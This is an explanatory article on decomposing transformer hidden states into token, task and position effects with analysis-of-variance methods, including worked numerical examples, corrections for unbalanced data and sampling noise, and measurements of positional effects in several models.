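# Factorial decomposition of transformer hidden states into token, task and position effects

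## Hidden states and the three factors

Factorial decomposition is a statistical method for studying the internal vectors of transformers, the neural networks behind large language models. After each layer, a transformer has one vector, called the hidden state, for every position in a text. That vector depends on the word at that position, the task set by the preceding text, and the position itself. The method collects hidden states from many texts and averages over all but one of these influences at a time, which gives a separate vector for each word, each task and each position. Adding the vectors for a given word, task and position predicts the hidden state, and the prediction error measures how far the influences depart from simple addition. Researchers also use these vectors to read information out of a model and to change its output.

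### From tokens to next-token scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It first looks up an embedding for each token, a learned vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector, so the vector at a position is always the original embedding plus all the updates so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A hidden state, written h, is the value of the residual stream at one position after a given layer. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

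After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, write out this last step in full. Apart from the rescaling, the computation of the logits is linear, so a vector added to the final hidden state predictably raises the scores of some tokens and lowers others. The effect of a vector added in the middle of the network is harder to predict because the vector still has to pass through the remaining layers.

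Positions can influence one another only through attention. The model computes a query vector for each position and a key vector for each possible source position. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Models that write text from left to right also need a causal mask. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, implements this mask by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so their weights become zero. The hidden state at position t then depends on the tokens up to and including t, but not on later ones.

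Without attention, hidden states would have no task effect. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which passes the embedding straight to the logits. At best, this model can predict which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Information about earlier tokens can reach a hidden state only through the updates that attention layers add.

### How position enters

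Attention alone captures word order only through the causal mask, so most models also encode position explicitly. Older models such as GPT-2 learn a vector for each position and add it to the token embedding at the input. *Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens* (2025) writes this sum as e_t = E(x_t) + p_t, where E(x_t) is the embedding of the token at position t and p_t is the position vector.

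Most open models now use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. It rotates each query and key by angles proportional to their positions before the model takes the dot product, and adds nothing to the residual stream. If R(m) is the rotation for position m, then R(m)ᵀR(n) = R(n − m), so the rotations affect the attention score only through the distance between the two positions, which is the same for tokens 47 and 50 as for tokens 100 and 103.

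The hidden states of a rotary model carry some information about absolute position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) attributes the resulting position dependence of attention to two sources. The first is the causal mask. A query at position 4 spreads its attention over four tokens and a query at position 400 over four hundred, so the softmax weights depend on absolute position even when the scores do not. The second is the residual stream. Once earlier layers have added something to it that varies with position, later queries and keys vary with position too. In the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models that Ruscio and colleagues examined, the dependence was overwhelmingly concentrated in the first few tokens and small after about the twenty-fifth.

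The first position is a poor place to look for the effect of a task, because it can attend only to itself, so its hidden state at every layer is a fixed function of the first token. Many models automatically insert the same start marker there, which makes that hidden state identical in every text.

### One prompt, three changes

In this literature, a task is whatever the context sets the model to do. The standard example comes from in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented GPT-3, made the procedure well known. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a user can get a translation by writing a few English sentences with their French versions and then a new English sentence. The prompt does not have to mention translation.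 In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) define a task more abstractly, as the function f that maps the inputs x in the prompt to their outputs f(x).

In the prompt "sea mer, bread pain, cat", the hidden state of interest is at "cat", where a capable model should give a high score to "chat". For simplicity, each word and each comma counts as one token, so "cat" is the seventh. Each of the three factors (token, task and position) can change while the other two stay fixed.

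| Prompt | What changes | Current token | Task | Position | Expected next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sea mer, bread pain, cat | (starting point) | cat | English to French | 7 | chat |
| sea mer, bread pain, dog | token | dog | English to French | 7 | chien |
| sea mar, bread pan, cat | task | cat | English to Spanish | 7 | gato |
| milk lait, sea mer, bread pain, cat | position | cat | English to French | 10 | chat |

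All three changes alter the hidden state at the last token, even the change of position, which doesn't affect the correct answer. But single comparisons like these can mix several effects. The last prompt moves "cat" three places to the right and also adds an example, so a difference in the hidden state might reflect the position or the stronger evidence for French. The Spanish prompt changes both the task and two of the words the model has just processed.

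Careful design removes some of these problems. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts about the interval between two dates, with varying names, nouns and days of the month. It used only variants with the same number of tokens, so that a shift in position could not be mistaken for an effect of wording. Using many prompts and comparing averages addresses the rest.

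### Comparing averages

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) is the standard statistical tool for such comparisons. A school authority might have test results for pupils taught by several methods in several towns. It can average the results for each method over all towns and for each town over all methods, then compare each average with the overall average. Method and town are the factors, and the individual methods and towns are their levels. The difference between a level's average and the overall average is that level's main effect. If a method works better in one town than the two main effects predict, there is an interaction between method and town. Results also vary among pupils taught by the same method in the same town, and this variation is the within-cell remainder.

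In a transformer, the measured outcome is a hidden state, so every average and every main effect is a vector. The token effect of "cat" is the average of all hidden states at "cat", taken over tasks and positions, minus the overall average. The effect of the English-to-French task is the average over tokens and positions within its prompts, minus the same overall average. These averages separate the factors only if the sample is reasonably balanced. If the French prompts were mostly about animals and the Spanish ones mostly about food, much of the apparent effect of the French task would come from animal words.

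*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2024) introduces its decomposition in terms of ANOVA, with the hidden state as the response variable. Researchers usually borrow only part of ANOVA. Arora and colleagues use its method of splitting a quantity into parts but omit its significance tests, because they are interested in the shape of the parts and how the model uses them.

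### Why one might expect sums

ANOVA does not guarantee that interactions will be small. The reason to expect that they might be is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. The best-known example is word arithmetic, in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024) points out that this pattern requires the differences to be equal, so that the four words form a parallelogram, which is a stronger condition than the existence of directions. In the translation example, switching from French to Spanish would have to shift the hidden state by the same vector whether the current token is "cat" or "dog". Yan and colleagues explicitly describe this condition, called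 additivity, as a form of the linear representation hypothesis. It can be written as h ≈ μ_t + θ_k + ν_a, where μ_t is the average hidden state at position t, θ_k the effect of task k and ν_a the effect of the current token a.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives two architectural reasons for the hypothesis. Networks consist largely of linear maps with a constant added, which handle information stored along straight directions with little distortion, and the repeated rescaling of hidden states may favor directions over lengths. These are reasons to expect a tendency. The residual stream is a sum by construction, but this does not support the hypothesis. A feed-forward layer that receives the token and the task together can add an update that depends on their combination, and it may be impossible to split that update into a token part and a task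 part.

The evidence for the linear representation hypothesis is mixed. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues note that one set of word vectors reached 75% accuracy on one collection of analogies but fell below 30% on a larger one. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which clearly contradicts the strong version. The weak version is compatible with these circles but hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues question whether it should be called a hypothesis.

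Factorial decomposition can accommodate circular representations because it assigns each level of a factor its own vector and makes no assumption about how those vectors are arranged. Seven weekday vectors, for example, can form a circle and still add to a task vector. Additivity would fail if the circle changed shape or orientation from one task to the next. Therefore, neither evidence against the strong hypothesis nor evidence for linear directions elsewhere settles whether token, task and position combine by addition.

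### Decompositions that trace a single computation

Other methods also write a hidden state as a sum of vectors and are easy to confuse with this one. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022) splits the output vectors of BERT, an early transformer, by network component. The four terms are the input embedding, the total contribution of attention, the total contribution of the feed-forward parts and the accumulated constants. Their sum matches the real vector to within one ten-millionth in each coordinate. The input embedding's share of the whole declines to 0.045 at the last layer. Mickus and colleagues stress that the terms are not independent, because the rescaling of each term depends on the size of earlier hidden states.

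Oh and Schuler split each hidden state by source token. They carry a separate vector for each input token through all the layers, plus one for the constants. Because the feed-forward parts are not linear, they replace each one with its tangent line at the value that actually occurred, which leaves the result for that input unchanged. Subtracting one token's share from the logits then measures how much that token mattered to the prediction.

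For the prompt "sea mer, bread pain, cat", the first method would show how much of the hidden state at "cat" came from attention, and the second would show how much came from "mer". Both trace one computation on one input, so neither yields a vector for English-to-French translation in general, which exists only as an average over many prompts. Because it is an average, a task effect does not show which layer or which earlier word produced it. The meaning of "token" also differs between the methods, because Oh and Schuler attribute parts of a hidden state to every token in the context, whereas the token effect concerns only the token at the current position.

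Both approaches are exact, though Arora and colleagues emphasize that the factorial split is an exact identity only if it keeps all the interactions and any remainder. How much the main effects cover without those terms is an empirical question.

### Different studies, different factors

How well a set of factors describes hidden states depends on which factors a researcher chooses. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers applied to its hidden states distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when the pieces were labelled "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. The hidden states were equally structured in both tests, but only the second set of labels matched that structure.

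The main studies of factorial decomposition use different sets of factors. Song and Zhong cross position with text sequence in pretrained models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2. Their context effect is the average over all positions of one passage, so it mixes topic, style and any task the passage sets, and most of the current token's contribution ends up in the residual. Yan and colleagues cross task with current token and subtract the average at each position. They work mainly with small transformers trained from scratch on artificial sequences, where a task may be a particular loaded die whose rolls make up the sequence.

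Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, apply the method to six pretrained models with word and grammatical class as factors. They ask, for instance, whether "walk" used as a verb is more than the sum of "walk" and "verb". Grammatical class describes how a sentence uses a word, so it differs from a task. In Arora and colleagues' date prompts, the factors are three month names in fixed slots. They mainly study the interactions, because the right answer depends on all three months jointly.

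*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates position from content in models that process image patches. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) crosses facts with tasks and finds a significant interaction, but it analyzes the log-probability of the correct answer, not hidden states. No published study appears to cross token, task and position in a single analysis of variance on a pretrained language model. Percentages from the separate studies have different denominators, so they cannot be added together.

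## Computing the effects by averaging

Suppose a researcher has collected hidden states from one layer at T positions, in K tasks and with V different current tokens, and has n samples of every combination. Each combination is a cell. Its cell mean, M_tka, is the average of the n hidden states at position t, in task k, with current token a. A missing index stands for an average over all levels of that factor, so M_k is the average of all the cell means for task k. The full model is

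h = μ + π_t + θ_k + ν_a + interactions + ε

where μ is the overall mean, π_t the positional effect, θ_k the task effect, ν_a the token effect and ε the within-cell remainder. Each pair of factors has an interaction, and there is one more for all three together. Averaging and subtracting gives every term.

| Term | Estimate | Cells per value |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean μ | average of all M_tka | TKV |
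| Positional effect π_t | M_t − μ | KV |
| Task effect θ_k | M_k − μ | TV |
| Token effect ν_a | M_a − μ | TK |
| Position–task interaction | M_tk − M_t − M_k + μ | V |
| Position–token interaction | M_ta − M_t − M_a + μ | K |
| Task–token interaction γ_ka | M_ka − M_k − M_a + μ | T |
| Three-way interaction | M_tka minus all the terms above | 1 |
| Within-cell remainder ε | h − M_tka | 1/n |

The interaction formulas follow the same pattern as the others. The task–token interaction is what remains of M_ka after subtracting μ, θ_k and ν_a, and writing out the two main effects gives the expression in the table. LibreTexts' *Analysis of a balanced two factor ANOVA model* gives the same estimators for a single-number outcome. For hidden states, the same arithmetic applies to each dimension separately.

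Published studies use smaller versions of this model. Yan and colleagues fix one position at a time, which leaves h = μ_t + θ_k + ν_a + γ_ka + ε. At a fixed position, the task effect also contains any position–task interaction, because M_tk − M_t is the sum of the two. To deal with this, they define the task vector as the limit for long contexts. In practice, they average over a window of roughly 15 to 30 late positions, where the context has made the task nearly certain.

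Song and Zhong cross position with text. Their design is balanced because every text has exactly one hidden state at each position. But with one sample per cell, the cell mean is the sample itself, so the interaction between position and text can't be separated from variation within the cell, and their residual contains both.

### Why the variance splits exactly

The size of a term is measured by its sum of squares. This is computed by adding the squared lengths of the term's vectors, then multiplying by the number of cells each vector covers. For the task effects, this gives TV Σ‖θ_k‖². The total sum of squares is the sum of ‖h − μ‖² over all samples, divided by n so that each cell counts once. In a balanced design, the sums of squares of the eight terms below μ in the table add up to exactly this total.

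Expanding ‖h − μ‖² gives the squared length of each term plus cross terms, such as twice the dot product of θ_k and ν_a. When every task occurs equally often with every token, the sum of these dot products is proportional to (Σθ_k)·(Σν_a). Both sums are zero because main effects are deviations from an overall average. Interactions sum to zero over each of their indices, and remainders sum to zero within each cell, so the other cross terms also sum to zero.

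The proof doesn't require θ_k and ν_a to be perpendicular. The sums of squares would still add up if the two vectors pointed in the same direction, because the cross terms cancel when summed over samples. Whether task and token effects occupy different directions in hidden-state space has to be measured separately.

Neuroscientists used this split before language model researchers did. In *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) applied it to recordings from animals performing tasks, where a single neuron often responds to both the stimulus and the animal's decision. They averaged firing rates to obtain parts that depend on time, stimulus, decision and the stimulus–decision interaction. In a balanced data set, both the total variance and the whole covariance matrix split into contributions from these parts.

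After averaging, their method finds two sets of directions for each part, one for reading the factor out of the full activity and another for reconstructing the averages. It does this by minimizing ‖X_φ − FDX‖², where X is the full data, X_φ the averaged part, D the readout and F the reconstruction. In recordings of 832 neurons from monkeys comparing vibrations on a fingertip, a single part accounted for an average of 98% of the variance in each of the first 15 components, compared with 76% for ordinary principal component analysis. *Gesture encoding in human left precentral gyrus neuronal ensembles* applies the method to three crossed factors: time, gesture and hand condition.

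### A worked example at one position

Two tasks, two tokens and two-dimensional hidden states are enough to show the calculation. The cell means at one position are as follows.

| | Token a | Token b | Task average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | (3.5, 4) | (2.5, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Task 2 | (0.5, 4) | (1.5, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Token average | (2, 4) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |

The overall mean is (2, 2). Subtracting it from the task averages gives θ_1 = (1, 0) and θ_2 = (−1, 0), and subtracting it from the token averages gives ν_a = (0, 2) and ν_b = (0, −2). For task 1 with token a, the overall mean and the main effects add up to (2, 2) + (1, 0) + (0, 2) = (3, 4). The actual cell mean is (3.5, 4), so the interaction is (0.5, 0). The interaction is also (0.5, 0) for task 2 with token b, and it is (−0.5, 0) in the other two cells.

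Each task effect covers two cells, so the task sum of squares is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The token sum of squares is 2 × (4 + 4) = 16, and the interaction sum of squares is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The three sums add up to 21, which is also the sum of the squared distances of the four cell means from (2, 2). The interaction is therefore 1/21 of the between-cell total, or just under 5%. Yan and colleagues use this ratio to measure non-additivity and report values from below 0.1% to about 50%, depending on the experiment and layer.

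The ratio leaves out the within-cell remainder. If hidden states varied widely within each cell, the main effects could account for 95% of the differences between cell means and still predict individual hidden states badly. Yan and colleagues therefore also report the within-cell share of the total variance.

### Unequal cell counts

Ordinary text is never balanced. Some tokens are common at the start of a passage, and some tasks favor particular words. The worked example shows the consequences once it has two positions, with positional effects (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Three quarters of the occurrences of token a are at the first position and three quarters of those of token b at the second. The tokens are equally common overall, and both tasks occur equally often with each token at each position. Averaging over tasks gives these values:

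| | Token a | Token b | Raw position mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | (5, 4) | (5, 0) | (5, 3) |
| Second position | (−1, 4) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Raw token mean | (3.5, 4) | (0.5, 0) | (2, 2) |

The true difference between the tokens is (0, 4) at both positions. The difference between the raw token means is (3, 4). The 3 comes entirely from position, because token a occurs mostly where the first coordinate is high.

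If we first subtract the raw position means, we overcorrect. The mean at the first position is (5, 3) partly because three quarters of the tokens there are a, so subtracting it also removes some of the token effect. Token a then averages (0, 1.5) and token b (0, −1.5), a difference of only (0, 3).

Giving every cell equal weight solves the problem. The average of (5, 4) and (−1, 4) is (2, 4), the average of (5, 0) and (−1, 0) is (2, 0), and the difference is (0, 4). OnlineStatBook's *Unequal Sample Sizes* explains that these unweighted means control for the other factor, whereas means weighted by sample size confound the two factors. The estimates in the table of formulas are unweighted means because they average cell means rather than individual samples.

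The drawback of an unweighted average is that a cell with two samples counts as much as a cell with two thousand. *STAT 516 Lec 07* (Gregory, 2026) gives the variance of such an average over b cells as σ²/b² times the sum of 1/n over those cells, where σ² is the variance within a cell and n is the number of samples in it. One very small cell can dominate this sum.

Kobak and colleagues rebalance their data in the same way, giving every combination equal weight however often it occurs. To show why this is needed, they give an example in which two measured variables are uncorrelated when each of four combinations has ten data points. When two of the combinations have 100 points instead, the correlation rises to 0.8, although the underlying effects are unchanged.

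The problem can arise even in artificial data. In Yan and colleagues' dice experiment, each task is a loaded die and the tokens are its faces, so each task favors some tokens. A raw average over one die's rolls therefore includes each face's token effect, weighted by how often that face comes up. They estimate task vectors from such raw averages but test additivity with equally weighted cell means. In their Markov chain experiment, where each token depends randomly on the one before, task and token labels shared only about 3% of their variance, which limits the contamination.

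### Regression on indicator variables

Regression can estimate all the effects jointly and does not need every cell to contain data. The inputs are indicator variables, one for each level of each factor, equal to 1 if a sample has that level and 0 otherwise. The model is

h = b + W_pos e_t + W_task e_k + W_tok e_a + ε

where each e is a column of indicators, each W is a matrix with one vector per level, and b is a constant vector. Least squares chooses b and the three matrices to minimize the total squared length of ε. One indicator per factor has to go, because the indicators of a factor always sum to 1 and so duplicate the constant. In a balanced design the fitted main effects are the same as those from averaging.

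In the unbalanced example, regression on position, task and token recovers the true difference of (0, 4) by comparing tokens within positions. At the first position, subtracting the position mean from the hidden states gives (0, 1) for token a and (0, −3) for token b, a difference of (0, 4). At the second position, the values are (0, 3) and (0, −1), with the same difference. The subtraction preserves the difference between tokens, and the error of 1 arises only when the researcher then averages by token across positions. Equivalently, one can subtract the position means from both the hidden states and the token indicators, then regress the resulting hidden states on the resulting indicators.

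Yan and colleagues subtract position means from the hidden states only, and then regress on task and token indicators. Their samples come from positions 170 to 189 of a Markov chain, where token frequencies have settled and barely depend on position, so this shortcut should do little harm. It would be riskier near the beginning of natural text.

Regression recovers the effects, but it can't divide the variance uniquely among them when the sample is unbalanced. The variance per hidden state in the unbalanced example is 14.25. Token indicators alone explain 6.25 of it, because they also capture part of the positional effect. If position enters the regression first, adding the token indicators explains only 3 more. In a balanced sample, they would explain 4 in either order. Gregory shows the same ambiguity in measurements from 55 mice. The sum of squares for a genetic modification is 127,271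 if it enters before diet and 110,659 if it enters after. Gregory calls these sequential sums of squares meaningless for unbalanced designs and recommends testing a factor by comparing the full model with one that lacks it.

Partial R² is a comparison of this kind. R² is the share of the variance that a regression explains, and for a factor A

partial R² = (R²_all − R²_without A) / (1 − R²_without A).

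The denominator is the variance that the other factors leave unexplained, and the numerator is the part of it that A explains. In the unbalanced example, position and token together leave a variance of 1.25 unexplained, and adding the task reduces this to 0.25. The partial R² of the task is therefore 1/1.25 = 0.80, even though the task accounts for only 7% of the total variance. The corresponding values for position and token are 0.96 and 0.92. The three values add up to far more than 1 because each has its own denominator, so a high partial R² does not mean that a factor dominates the hidden state.

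Partial R² also depends on which other variables are in the model. Yan and colleagues include the model's output logits as a third group alongside task and token. In their Markov-chain experiment, the logits share 36% of their variance with the task labels and 35% with the token labels. Variance that task and logits could both explain counts toward neither group's partial R², so a low value for task can mean either that the hidden states lack task information or that the logits duplicate it. Yan and colleagues also report each group's R² on its own, which helps distinguish the two cases.

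Some inputs have no discrete levels. In another of Yan and colleagues' experiments, each sequence consists of input–output pairs. The input x is a list of six random numbers, the output is a weighted sum of them plus noise, and the task is the set of weights. No input occurs twice, so there are no cells to average. Analysis of covariance replaces the token effect with a linear function, h = μ_t + θ_k + Bx, where the matrix B maps the six numbers to a shift in the hidden state. Additivity means that every task has the same B. To test this, Yan and colleagues fit a second model in which each task has its own matrix B_k, and measure interaction as (R²_full − R²_additive) / R²_full. A linear function can capture only straight-line dependence on x, whereas separate token effects can take any shape, so any curved dependence ends up in the remainder, even if it is identical in all tasks.

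### Choosing a zero point

Adding the same vector c to every task effect and subtracting it from μ leaves every predicted hidden state unchanged, and the same is true for token and positional effects. The data therefore determine only the differences between levels of a factor, such as θ_1 − θ_2, and the choice of zero is a convention. The averaging formulas define effects relative to the overall mean, so the effects of each factor sum to zero. Gregory instead sets the effect of one baseline level of each factor to zero, which is also a common convention.

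The two conventions can give different answers if the model includes interactions. With task 1 and token a as the baseline, the effect of task 2 in the worked example is (0.5, 4) − (3.5, 4) = (−3, 0). The difference between the main effects, θ_2 − θ_1, is (−2, 0). The baseline effect compares the tasks for token a only, while the difference between the main effects averages the comparison over both tokens. Regression software often uses the baseline convention by default, so its coefficients are not necessarily main effects.

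Lengths and angles depend on the zero point too. Two task effects that sum to zero always point in opposite directions. Three task effects of equal length that sum to zero must be 120 degrees apart. Adding a fourth task moves the overall mean and changes all the existing task effects, but not the differences between them. Anyone reporting the angle between two task vectors therefore needs to specify the set of tasks that defined zero.

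Yan and colleagues switch conventions in a proof that two additional transformer layers could turn sums of task and token vectors into correct predictions. The proof requires that no task or token vector be a linear combination of the others, which is impossible if the task vectors sum to zero. They therefore shift the zero point, which doesn't change the hidden states that the vectors represent.

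### Large vocabularies and empty cells

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Crossing it with 12 tasks and 100 positions gives 60 million cells, and ten samples of each would require 600 million hidden states. More data would not fill every cell, because a few tokens make up most of any text and many combinations hardly ever occur. For example, a prompt for the capitals of countries will rarely end in "although".

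Even with two levels per factor, a large corpus can contain too few examples of many combinations. Houghton and colleagues searched 706,323 words of annotated English for word forms that occurred at least ten times as a noun and at least ten times as a verb, and found 78. The usual solution is to analyze only common tokens, but the resulting effects then describe only those tokens.

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) uses a nested design instead of crossed factors. It groups hidden states by the next token, keeps tokens that occur at least 50 times, and sorts these tokens into broader categories. Because each token belongs to only one category, the variance splits exactly into differences between categories, differences between tokens within a category, and variation within a token, even when the counts are very unequal. Between 79 and 91% of the variance was within tokens in all the models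 except GPT-2 XL. However, a nested design cannot test additivity, because no token occurs in more than one category.

Kobak and colleagues point out that filling in missing combinations always requires an additional assumption. An additive regression assumes that the interactions are zero. If task 2 with token b were missing from the worked example, the regression would predict a cell mean of (0.5, 4) + (2.5, 0) − (3.5, 4) = (−0.5, 0), but the true cell mean is (1.5, 0). The regression would still fit the other three cells perfectly, and the measured interaction would be zero. A good fit on the available cells is therefore weak evidence of additivity if most cells are empty.

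Regression also fails for some patterns of empty cells. If two tasks share no tokens, they can't be compared directly with the token held fixed. The tasks must either share some tokens or be linked by a chain of other tasks in which each task shares tokens with the next.

### Apparent interaction from sampling noise

Cells with few samples make additive data look non-additive. A cell mean based on n independent samples differs from the true mean by a random error whose expected squared length is σ²/n, where σ² is the within-cell variance summed over all dimensions. The errors in different cells are unrelated, so they rarely fit a sum of task and token effects, and most of what doesn't fit counts as interaction.

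For K tasks and V tokens at one position, the errors contribute KVσ²/n in total. The overall mean absorbs σ²/n of this, the task effects (K − 1)σ²/n and the token effects (V − 1)σ²/n. The rest is the expected interaction sum of squares when additivity holds perfectly:

(K − 1)(V − 1)σ²/n.

With 12 tasks and 1,000 tokens, about 92% of the noise goes into the interaction. In the worked example, K and V are both 2, so a within-cell variance of 10 and ten samples per cell would produce an expected interaction of 1 from noise alone, which is as large as the interaction in the example.

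This problem should have little effect on Yan and colleagues' discrete experiments. They use three tasks, six tokens and 1,024 sequences per task, which gives an average of about 170 sequences per cell, and the within-cell variance at the last position is at most 7% of the total. By the formula, noise should contribute well under 0.1% of the between-cell total, so it cannot explain the large interactions in some late layers. Noise would be a much bigger problem in a study of thousands of tokens with ten samples each.

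One correction is to estimate σ² from the spread within cells and subtract the expected noise from each sum of squares. Kobak and colleagues do this, dividing the noise among the terms in proportion to their degrees of freedom (the factors K − 1, V − 1 and (K − 1)(V − 1) above). Houghton and colleagues instead split the samples in each cell into two halves, compute the interaction vectors separately in each half, and take the dot product of the two estimates. The errors in the two halves are independent and cancel on average, so the expected dot product is the true squared length.

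They checked this on simulated data in which the interaction made up 10% of the structure. The median estimate stayed between 10.0 and 10.1% as the within-cell variance rose from 1 to 50 times the variance between cells. Individual corrected estimates are still uncertain, however. When the true interaction was zero and each cell had ten samples, one simulation in twenty gave a share above 6.4%. With 100 samples per cell, this threshold fell to 0.8%.

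Both corrections assume independent samples. Hidden states from neighboring positions in the same text share most of their context, so a thousand of them may contain little more information than a few dozen texts. Assigning each whole text to one half keeps the errors of the two halves independent.

### Dimensions with extreme variance

A sum of squares adds up all dimensions of the hidden state, so the dimensions with the largest values contribute most. Transformers typically have a few dimensions with far larger averages and variances than the rest. A dimension with 100 times the usual standard deviation contributes as much variance as 10,000 ordinary ones, so a percentage of variance for the whole hidden state may describe only a few dimensions.

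In their study of words and grammatical classes, Houghton and colleagues divide each dimension by its standard deviation, which gives all dimensions equal weight. This rescaling hardly changed the interaction share, which in the largest Pythia model was 24.2% with rescaling and 23.8% without. It had a much larger effect on the overlap between word and class directions, reducing it from 0.0234 to 0.0055.

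Rescaling the dimensions can change the interaction's share considerably, but it cannot create or remove an interaction, because within each dimension it multiplies every term by the same number. In the worked example, the task effects and the interaction lie in the first dimension and the token effects in the second. Multiplying the first dimension by ten raises the interaction's share from 5% to 19%. Dividing each dimension by the standard deviation of its four cell means instead gives 10%.

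Equal weighting, however, amplifies dimensions that barely vary and may matter little to the model's output. Effect vectors from rescaled data are in the wrong units for editing, so a researcher has to multiply each coordinate by its original standard deviation before adding the vector to a hidden state.

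## The positional effect and how to remove it

The average hidden state at position t, μ_t, equals the overall mean plus the positional effect π_t. Anyone studying tokens or tasks has to remove the positional effect or hold it constant. The best method depends on the effect's size, directions and origin. Song and Zhong measured its size and directions in GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2. They ran about 6,400 passages, typically 512 tokens long, through each model and averaged the hidden states at each position. They left out the first token because its hidden state is unusual.

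### A smooth curve in a few dimensions

The effects of successive positions form a continuous curve, often a spiral, when plotted along their two main directions. An average of 8 to 13 directions were distinguishable from noise, depending on the model and dataset, in hidden states with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The table shows averages over layers for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

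| Model | Position encoding | Directions above noise | Relative norm | Cosine with context effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned vectors added at the input | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | learned vectors added at the input | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | attention penalty that grows with distance | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | rotary | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The square of the relative norm is the variance of the positional effect along its strongest direction, divided by the variance of the hidden states along theirs. This ratio is about 70% in GPT-2 and about 2% in Llama 2. It is not position's share of the total variance, which also includes the weaker directions.

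Individual layers differ widely from these averages. GPT-2's relative norm is 1.00 at the input, 0.97 at layer 8, 0.48 at layer 11 and 0.08 at the last layer. Song and Zhong suggest that position information is no longer needed so close to the prediction. Llama 2 starts at 0.04, although it adds no position vectors to its input. This value can only come from sampling noise and differences in which tokens occur at which positions, so it shows roughly how large the measure is when the model contributes no positional effect.

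The number of directions can also be misleading. Song and Zhong report a second measure, the stable rank, which is the total positional variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. It is about 1.9 in most layers of GPT-2, as expected for a curve that lies mostly in a plane. In Llama 2 it is between 1.00 and 1.05 at nearly every depth they list for OpenWebText, so one of the nine directions carries at least 95% of the positional variance. A few dimensions with extreme values at a few early positions could produce this pattern.

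The openings of passages tend to differ from what follows, which could create a positional effect unrelated to how the model handles position. Song and Zhong therefore also fed BLOOM random tokens. The curve was still smooth and had about the same number of dimensions.

Nobody appears to have repeated these measurements of size and angle on the language models of 2025 and 2026. The closest recent work, *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski, 2026), trained its own small models and reserved 48 of 768 dimensions for position. The top two directions accounted for 94% of the variance in the learned position vectors, compared with 23% in a model that stored position and content in the same dimensions. Position may therefore need even fewer dimensions than Song and Zhong's counts suggest, at least if the model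 also has information about the distances between tokens, as the model with reserved dimensions did.

### Why a smooth curve needs few dimensions

Song and Zhong prove that smoothness limits the number of dimensions. Their theorem concerns the cosines between the positional effects of all pairs of positions, arranged in a square table. The table is smooth if neighboring entries differ little. The theorem approximates it with k slow cosine waves and bounds the error by

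6R / (8k)^m,

where R measures the roughness of the table, based on differences between neighboring entries taken m times over. For m = 2, ten waves leave an error of at most about 0.001R, and twenty waves a quarter of that. Because k waves span at most k dimensions, positional effects with a smooth table must lie close to a space of k dimensions. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies account for 99.7% of the table.

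The theorem assumes that all positional effects are equally long, and it doesn't explain why trained models are smooth. Song and Zhong attribute the smoothness to language data, and they tested this by training a small transformer on addition problems written as strings of digits. Its table of cosines had abrupt breaks, and the ten lowest frequencies explained only about half of the table. The model solved over 99% of problems with numbers of the lengths it had seen in training, 5 to 10 digits, but only 8% to 33% of problems with shorter numbers. A version with rotary encoding had a similarly uneven table and solved 13% to 39% of the problems with shorter numbers.

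Song and Zhong believe that the lack of smoothness prevents the model from handling other lengths, but the experiment shows only that the two occur together. The breaks also have a simpler explanation. In an addition problem, the plus and equals signs can appear only in certain places, so neighboring positions contain different mixtures of tokens. Part of the token effect then ends up in the position means, as in the numerical example of correlated tokens and positions. In ordinary text, the mixture of tokens is nearly the same at positions 200 and 201.

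### Angles between position and context

Song and Zhong describe positional and context effects as nearly orthogonal. This fits GPT-2 and BERT, where the cosine between the effects is about 0.05 or less, but is doubtful for the other two models. In Llama 2, the cosine is 0.19 on web pages and on code and 0.32 on WikiText, well above the paper's random baseline of about 0.1. The standard deviation across layers is 0.24 on web pages, larger than the average, so some layers must have much higher values.

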